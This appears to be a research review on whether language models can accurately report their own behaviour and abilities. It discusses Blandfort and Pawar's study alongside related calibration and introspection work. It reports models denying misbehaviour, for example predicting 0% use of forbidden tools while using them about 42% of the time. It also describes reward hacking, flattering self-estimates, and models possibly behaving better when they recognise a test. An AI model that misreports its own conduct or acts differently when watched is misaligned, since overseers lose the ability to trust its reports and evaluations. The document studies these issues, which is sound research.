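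Other wordings each worked for at most one model. When the question was phrased in slang and added that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick admitted to using forbidden tools in some scenarios, and its answers correlated at .47 with its behavior. The same wording produced only zeros or noise from other models.

Explaining the test in more detail made the denial worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average reward hacking rate of 75% from the short description, but 0% once the description said the behavior was choosing a wrong answer for points. Since Gemini had already given a high estimate for itself, the 0% is at least partly an effect of how the question sounds.

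These experiments make it less likely that models are hiding detailed self-knowledge, but they can't rule it out. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that a model that lacks self-knowledge and one that consistently misreports it can give the same answers.

Testing models on new scenarios predicted agentic misalignment best. The researchers had another model write these scenarios from a short description of each condition, then counted how often the tested model misbehaved. These counts correlated at .56 with the original results, far higher than any form of self-report. The method did poorly on the other evaluations, and its overall average correlation was .14. Showing the original items to the model that wrote the scenarios didn't help. It lowered the correlation for agentic misalignment to .27, because the new scenarios copied the email inbox format but rarely recreated the situation that led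 models to misbehave.

### Small and frontier models

The comparison by size uses only the four evaluations that consist of a single question and answer or a short exchange, because some large models never misbehaved on the agentic evaluations. Item-informed predictions correlated with behavior at .36 for the frontier models and .32 for the smaller ones. But self-advantage, measured against the behavior of the smaller models, was higher for the smaller models (.09) than for frontier models without reasoning (−.01) or with it (.03).

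Reasoning improved item-informed predictions by .06 for GPT-5.5 and .19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it improved predictions about AI in general by more (.26 and .28). Reasoning apparently helped these models work through the test items, which is useful for predicting any assistant's behavior.

Capability might still matter for plain self-reports. Across the twelve entries, the accuracy of self-reports correlated at .48 with exam scores. With so few entries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.13 to .83, which is compatible with both no effect and a strong one. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the entries as independent.

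### How far the negative result reaches

Blandfort and Pawar wrote down 13 predictions before the final test. Nine held as stated and one held in part. The central claim, that a question about the model itself has no meaningful advantage over a generic one, was among those that held. The self-advantage seen in two development evaluations did not reappear, giving scenario writers the original items did not help, and the comparison by size was too imprecise to support the planned wording. Not all of these failures favor the paper's thesis, and reporting them makes the other results more credible.

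That claim concerns correlations within each model, which test whether a model knows which subjects or scenarios bring out its bad behavior. A model could fail at this and still know that it gives in less than other models. The intervals also come from resampling combinations of model and evaluation, so they describe this collection better than they describe new models.

The paper offers one argument that overall levels are generic too. For each evaluation, the average of the other models' self-reports was off by almost exactly as much as the model's own self-report, for instance by 32 points in both cases for forbidden tools. But these errors are averaged over models, so they would nearly match even if every model had reported its own level perfectly. If three models report 10, 20 and 30, the averages of the other two are 25, 20 and 15, and both sets of numbers average 20.

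Models may also behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. Blandfort and Pawar did not control for this. The effect is most plausible in the agentic evaluations, where a conspicuous forbidden tool might reveal the test. If a model's good behavior depended on recognizing the test, its honest estimate of how it behaves elsewhere would look wrong.

### What a comparison between models could add

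Blandfort and Pawar released both the predictions and the measured behavior, so anyone can calculate between-model correlations without querying the models again. For each evaluation, one would average each entry's predicted and measured rates separately over conditions, then correlate the two averages across entries.

The published figures already show that self-reports about forbidden tools could not have helped anyone choose the safer models, because every entry predicted 0% use in every scenario. The prediction was right for Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and both versions of GPT-5.5, which never used a forbidden tool. The other nine entries used one about 42% of the time on average.

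The original analysis excludes those three well-behaved entries. Eight of the nine combinations excluded for constant good behavior belong to the three larger models. A comparison between models could keep all nine.

The flattering shift could be tested in the same way, by subtracting each model's estimate for AI in general from its estimate for itself and checking whether the models that place themselves furthest below AI in general also misbehave least. A positive correlation between this difference and measured misbehavior would mean that the shift contains information about the model, even though it makes nearly every model look too good.

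With only nine base models, either analysis could reveal a strong relationship but would easily miss a weak one. If the models were independent, a correlation on one evaluation would have to reach .67 to be significant. Averaging over evaluations would help, but the benefit would be limited because a model that behaves well on one evaluation probably behaves well on others.

### Models trained to predict themselves

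The best-known positive result, from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), seems to conflict with these findings. The paper fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own responses to hypothetical prompts, then compared them with other models trained on the same responses. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o trained to predict Llama. The paper took such advantages as evidence that a model can access information about itself that outside observers lack.

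The two studies asked models different types of questions. A typical question in this kind of training is what the second word of the model's response to a particular prompt would be. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model could answer by internally working out its response and reading off the second word. This would give it an advantage over other models even if it had no description of its own tendencies. The method helps much less with a question such as how often the model gives in on law questions, because the answer depends on many responses.

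Blandfort and Pawar tested whether the first skill leads to the second. They trained four models on about 30,000 questions like Binder's and measured both skills.

| Model | Correct predictions about single responses | Self-report correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | .18 → .19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | .13 → .20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | .03 → −.03 |
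| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | .02 → .04 |

Predictions about single responses improved greatly, but self-reports of rates hardly changed, which is good evidence that the two abilities are separate. The results don't replicate the most important part of Binder's finding, because the table doesn't include a second model trained on the same responses.

Training also explains part of the difference. Models in the main study saw the exact test items, so they had the same opportunity to work out their own responses, but without training they showed almost no self-advantage. Binder and colleagues also found no self-advantage on a sycophancy task (74.5% against 76.5% for the other model), and their models failed to predict properties of long responses.

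Blandfort and Pawar also trained models directly on rates. The models saw example questions and learned to state how many out of 100 they would answer with "yes". The researchers then used 40 new categories of question to test how well each model predicted its bias toward agreeing. Llama's correlation rose from .46 to .93, and the other three models also improved. But training also changed how the models answered, so the researchers warn that a trained model may partly describe how it behaved before training.

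Qwen2.5-72B's predictions fit its old behavior (.95) better than its new behavior (.85), which is consistent with its having memorized the old rates. Memorization can't fully explain the result for Llama, whose behavior changed most and whose predictions fit its new behavior (.93) better than its old behavior (.74). Perhaps training pushed Llama's answers and predictions in the same direction. The improvement carried over to only a few of the nine original evaluations, and to different ones for different models.

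A newer experiment found no privileged access even for single responses. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a specific edit to a prompt would change their response. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Training improved the models' predictions, but models trained on other models' responses did as well as those trained on their own, so the gain didn't depend on privileged access. The result limits Binder's conclusion without refuting it, because predicting what causes a response is a different task from predicting the response.

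### Replies and related tests

No one appears to have published a reply to or replication of Blandfort and Pawar's study, which came out only in September 2026. The closest independent evidence is *The Quine Test* (2026), which covers ten models. Each model wrote a description of itself, and a second model read it and then made 110 forced choices. If the description captured something specific about the first model, the second model's choices should have moved closer to the first model's. They moved no closer than after a generic prompt, with an upper bound of .01 on the average gain. When the second model instead read a list of the first model's actual answers, the gain was .097.

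This agrees with the finding that self-descriptions are generic, but it may reflect the limits of descriptions as much as a lack of self-knowledge. Descriptions distilled from the author's recorded choices did no better, so even a model that knew its preferences perfectly might have failed the same test. A general description may be too vague to determine 110 separate choices. Blandfort and Pawar avoid this problem by asking models for each rate directly.

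## Results for capabilities

Admitting a weakness in chemistry is less incriminating than admitting to blackmail, so models should be less prone to flat denial when the question is about ability. Studies of ability can address three separate questions:

- Do models that rate themselves as more able score higher? Answering this takes a between-model correlation.
- Does a model know which subjects it is weaker in than other models? Here the researcher has to remove the average profile first.
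- Does a model's confidence on single items track its correctness? This is a within-model question, with exam questions or coding tasks as the situations.

Most published work is about single items. It goes back at least to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), which reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence are correct.

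### How well people judge their own ability

People's ratings of their own ability predict their performance moderately well. Freund and Kasten (2012), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, combined 154 correlations between self-estimated and measured cognitive ability and found an overall correlation of .33. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses on abilities ranging from language to sport and found an average correlation of .29, with individual meta-analyses ranging from .09 to .63.

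These are correlations across people, so they are a benchmark only for correlations across models. Most pools of models are too small to detect a correlation of that size reliably. In a pool that mixes small models with the largest ones, the correlation may also exceed the benchmark just because the models' abilities vary so widely.

Freund and Kasten found that self-estimates were more accurate when the question named a clear comparison group. This supports asking models how they differ from a typical model.

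### Larger models that also claim more

Size is the main obstacle to interpreting a correlation between claimed and measured ability across models. Here are four invented models from two developers, each predicting its score on an exam:

| Model | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Small, developer A | 60 | 40 |
| Small, developer B | 60 | 50 |
| Large, developer A | 80 | 75 |
| Large, developer B | 80 | 65 |

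The correlation is .93, nearly three times the human benchmark. But the two large models' predictions are identical, so they don't help someone choose between those models. Models can produce this correlation just by reporting greater capabilities when they are larger, without any self-knowledge of how they differ from others of their size.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) collected data that could be used for this comparison. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, and warned them that failing later would be very costly. The models attempted the tasks in separate conversations. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Among the Claude models, this overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, while the Llama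 and GPT models showed no trend.

Overconfidence can fall without any improvement in self-knowledge. If three models each predict that they will solve 80% of the tasks but solve 40%, 50% and 60%, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20 even though the predictions are the same. The measure of capability also includes the models' BigCodeBench scores, so doing better on these tasks both raises a model's capability ranking and reduces its overconfidence. Barkan and colleagues plot predicted and actual success for each model but don't report the correlation between the two, and even a high correlation would need a control for general capability.

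### Knowing one's weak subjects

Blandfort and Pawar's capability evaluation comes closest to testing whether models know their own weak subjects. It uses the same subjects and questions as their pushback test, all from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The table gives average correlations across the 23 subjects in the final test.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's accuracy |
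|---|---|
| Description of the subject, asked about itself | .06 |
| Description of the subject, asked about AI in general | .10 |
| Exam questions, asked about itself | .43 |
| Exam questions, asked about AI in general | .40 |
| Exam questions, average of the other models' predictions about themselves | .62 |
| Average of the other models' measured accuracy | .83 |

These low correlations are weak evidence that the models lack self-knowledge, because the models found nearly the same subjects hard. Only about .04 of the reliable variation was specific to a model. Given that share and the correlation of .83 for the other models' accuracy, the noise ceiling must be roughly .85, so a model with perfect knowledge of its own profile would have beaten the average of the other models by only about .02.

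Models share nearly all of their profile of strong and weak subjects, so a model could have scored well by knowing which subjects AI models in general find hard. But given only a description of a subject, models mostly couldn't tell how hard it would be, whether the question was about themselves or about AI in general. They did somewhat better, at .29, when choosing which of two subjects they would score higher in.

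Blandfort and Pawar asked six models about one another by name, using the 34 development subjects. The five other models' predictions of Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy correlated with its actual accuracy at between .29 and .50, while Llama's predictions for itself correlated at only .07. This is consistent with Llama being worse than the others at judging what is hard for AI models in general, so it isn't evidence that Llama has a specific problem judging itself.

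Whether models overestimated or underestimated their accuracy also depended on what they saw first. Models that saw only a description of the exam underestimated their accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, but when they saw the exam questions, they overestimated it by 7.

A model may have no single level of skill to report in a subject as broad as medicine. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill, based on a task description, were comparatively unreliable predictors of success. Performance also varied greatly between tasks that used the same dataset, and expertise in the subject matter didn't explain the variation.

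### Good calibration without self-knowledge

A model's confidence on individual questions usually predicts its accuracy better than these subject-level reports do, but a model can be well calibrated just by judging difficulty. Suppose an exam has 50 easy questions that every model answers correctly 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones that every model answers correctly 30% of the time. A model that gives 90% confidence on the easy questions and 30% on the hard ones is perfectly calibrated.

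The model's confidence also tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Its AUROC, the usual measure of this, is .81, compared with .50 for guessing. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. However, the model's confidence contains no information about how the model differs from other models.

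Most of the models in Barkan and colleagues' coding experiment had an AUROC above .50. Larger and newer models generally did no better, though the Claude models showed an upward trend. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task privately before making their prediction. They did not test whether one model's predictions matched another model's successes equally well.

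In another experiment, the models received nine paid coding contracts in a row. They could decline a contract, or accept it and gain a dollar for success or lose one for failure. Barkan and colleagues built the sequences from 271 tasks that every model tested up to then had solved and 193 that every model had failed. A model could therefore have earned the maximum profit by judging difficulty perfectly, without any self-knowledge. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to make more money, mainly because they accepted fewer contracts, not because they got better at telling easy tasks from hard ones.

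The models' decisions closely followed their stated chances of success, which Barkan and colleagues take as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. But each model stated its chance of success and then its decision in the same reply, so it may have chosen the decision to match the stated chance.

Longer tasks gave models more information about their progress, but most made little use of it. Barkan and colleagues had ten model configurations, including GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning, fix problems in real software and predict their success after every action. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only four configurations distinguished successes from failures significantly better after finishing than after their first action. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

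### Decisions instead of statements

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided self-reports by having 17 models play a game. For each question, a model could answer or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. The goal was to get as many right as possible as a team. If a model can sense its own uncertainty, it should give its teammate the questions it got wrong in an earlier test.

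He used about 950 questions on science and general facts, each in a multiple-choice and a short-answer version. He measured the partial correlation between whether a model had earlier answered a question correctly and whether it chose to answer, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and question length. For models that return token probabilities, he also controlled for the model's guess of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

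Many of the partial correlations were significantly above zero, but none exceeded .3. More recent models did better, and the improvement was significant on three of the four question sets. When Ackerman replaced correctness with the spread of the model's probabilities over the answer options, the best model's correlation was nearly .5.

The controls account for what makes a question look hard to people, but a question may be hard for language models for other reasons. Most models will get a question wrong if it involves an obscure name that rarely appears online, and a model that passes on such questions would be credited with introspection. Ackerman had tested the models on the same questions, so he could also have controlled for the share of other models that answered each one correctly. That would have tested whether a model's decisions reflect its own knowledge in particular.

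Models sometimes passed more often on the kinds of questions they were better at. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted passing were associated with higher accuracy. For example, several models passed more often on questions with numeric answers, although they had done better than average on them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another.

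Ackerman's second game tested whether models can predict their own answers. He showed each model a question it had already answered, kept the answer hidden, and told it the answer was wrong. A model that can predict what it would say should give a different answer. Some models changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to answer again, but at best about half as often as they should have. This game is closer to Binder's questions about single responses than to a test of whether models know their abilities.

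These studies may not measure one underlying skill. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on Ackerman's games with 11 models, Claude models did unusually well and Gemini models did poorly. In Barkan and colleagues' coding experiment, most Claude models were worse than several Llama and GPT models at separating successes from failures. The newest models in both studies date from 2025, so neither trend is strong evidence about later models.

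### Predicting a success rate instead of one answer

A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore distinguish confidence in one answer from confidence in the model's ability to answer the question, which they call capability calibration. The target is the expected accuracy $\mu$, the share of correct answers over unlimited attempts. If $s$ is the stated confidence and $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then for each question

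$$(s-\mu)^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[(s-C)^2\right] - \mu(1-\mu)$$

A study that checks each prediction against one attempt will understate how well a model knows its abilities. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and gives 70% confidence. Its confidence matches its expected accuracy exactly, but its average squared error against single answers is .21, all of which comes from the randomness of its answers.

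Yang and colleagues compared ways of predicting the chance that a model solves a math problem at least once in a given number of attempts. They tested Olmo-3-7B, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. One method was a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. For a single attempt, the probe's squared error was about the same as that of an estimate based on one real attempt (.037 against .035 for Olmo). For 64 attempts, the probe's error was much lower (.015 against .080).

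A probe extracts information that the model may be unable to report, so a successful probe does not show that the model's self-reports are accurate. The probe may also be detecting how difficult the task is. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also predicts success in mathematics and coding from activations recorded before the model answers, and notes that earlier work left unclear what kind of difficulty such signals represent.

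| Study | Models | Statistic | Did newer or larger models do better? | Another model's confidence as a control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues, single coding tasks | Three families | AUROC | Only among Claude models | No |
| Barkan and colleagues, longer software tasks | 10 entries | AUROC | Mostly not | No |
| Ackerman, passing questions to a teammate | 17 | Partial correlation, at most .3 | Yes | No |
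| Yang and colleagues, repeated attempts | 3 | Squared error | Not tested | No |

### Comparing a model with its peers

Two other studies include the missing control. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had five models predict, without training for the task, which questions each of five models would get right. Models did not consistently predict their own correctness better than other models predicted it.

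Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide real differences, because models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model reading the same question. Any two of their three main models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B) were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems. Across all questions, probes using a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over those using another model's.

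The researchers then scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, significant in all nine combinations of model and dataset. They still had no advantage on math problems. The factual advantage grew stronger in the later layers of the network, so Ashuach and colleagues suggest that it comes from each model retrieving its own memories.

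The 5% probably overstates the advantage. On these questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so any information in the other model's activations about its own success pushes the prediction in the wrong direction. The contrast with mathematics is more convincing, because the same handicap applied there and produced no gap. Smaller models may thus carry some information about which facts they in particular remember, but probes can't show whether the models can put it into words.

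### Tasks that leave something to know

A better test of self-knowledge would use tasks on which models differ reliably. BigCodeBench looks promising because, on 676 of its 1,140 tasks, some of Barkan and colleagues' models succeeded and others failed. However, some of those differences are luck. If ten identical models each solve a task half the time, some will almost always succeed while others fail. Researchers therefore need several attempts per task to estimate each model's expected accuracy, and should use one set of attempts to select the tasks and another to score the models' predictions.

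Factual recall seems more suitable than mathematics, given Ashuach and colleagues' results. Which obscure facts a model can recall probably depends on its training data, while a hard proof is difficult for nearly every model. The topics should also be narrow. Differences between models on individual facts tend to cancel out over a subject as broad as law, but they might show up in questions about one country's court system, a minor language or a rarely used programming library.

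Researchers can compute the model-specific share of the reliable variation from the measured accuracies before asking the models anything. If that share were half, the average of the other models would correlate at only about .71 with a model's true profile, and accurate self-reports could correlate with it clearly more strongly.
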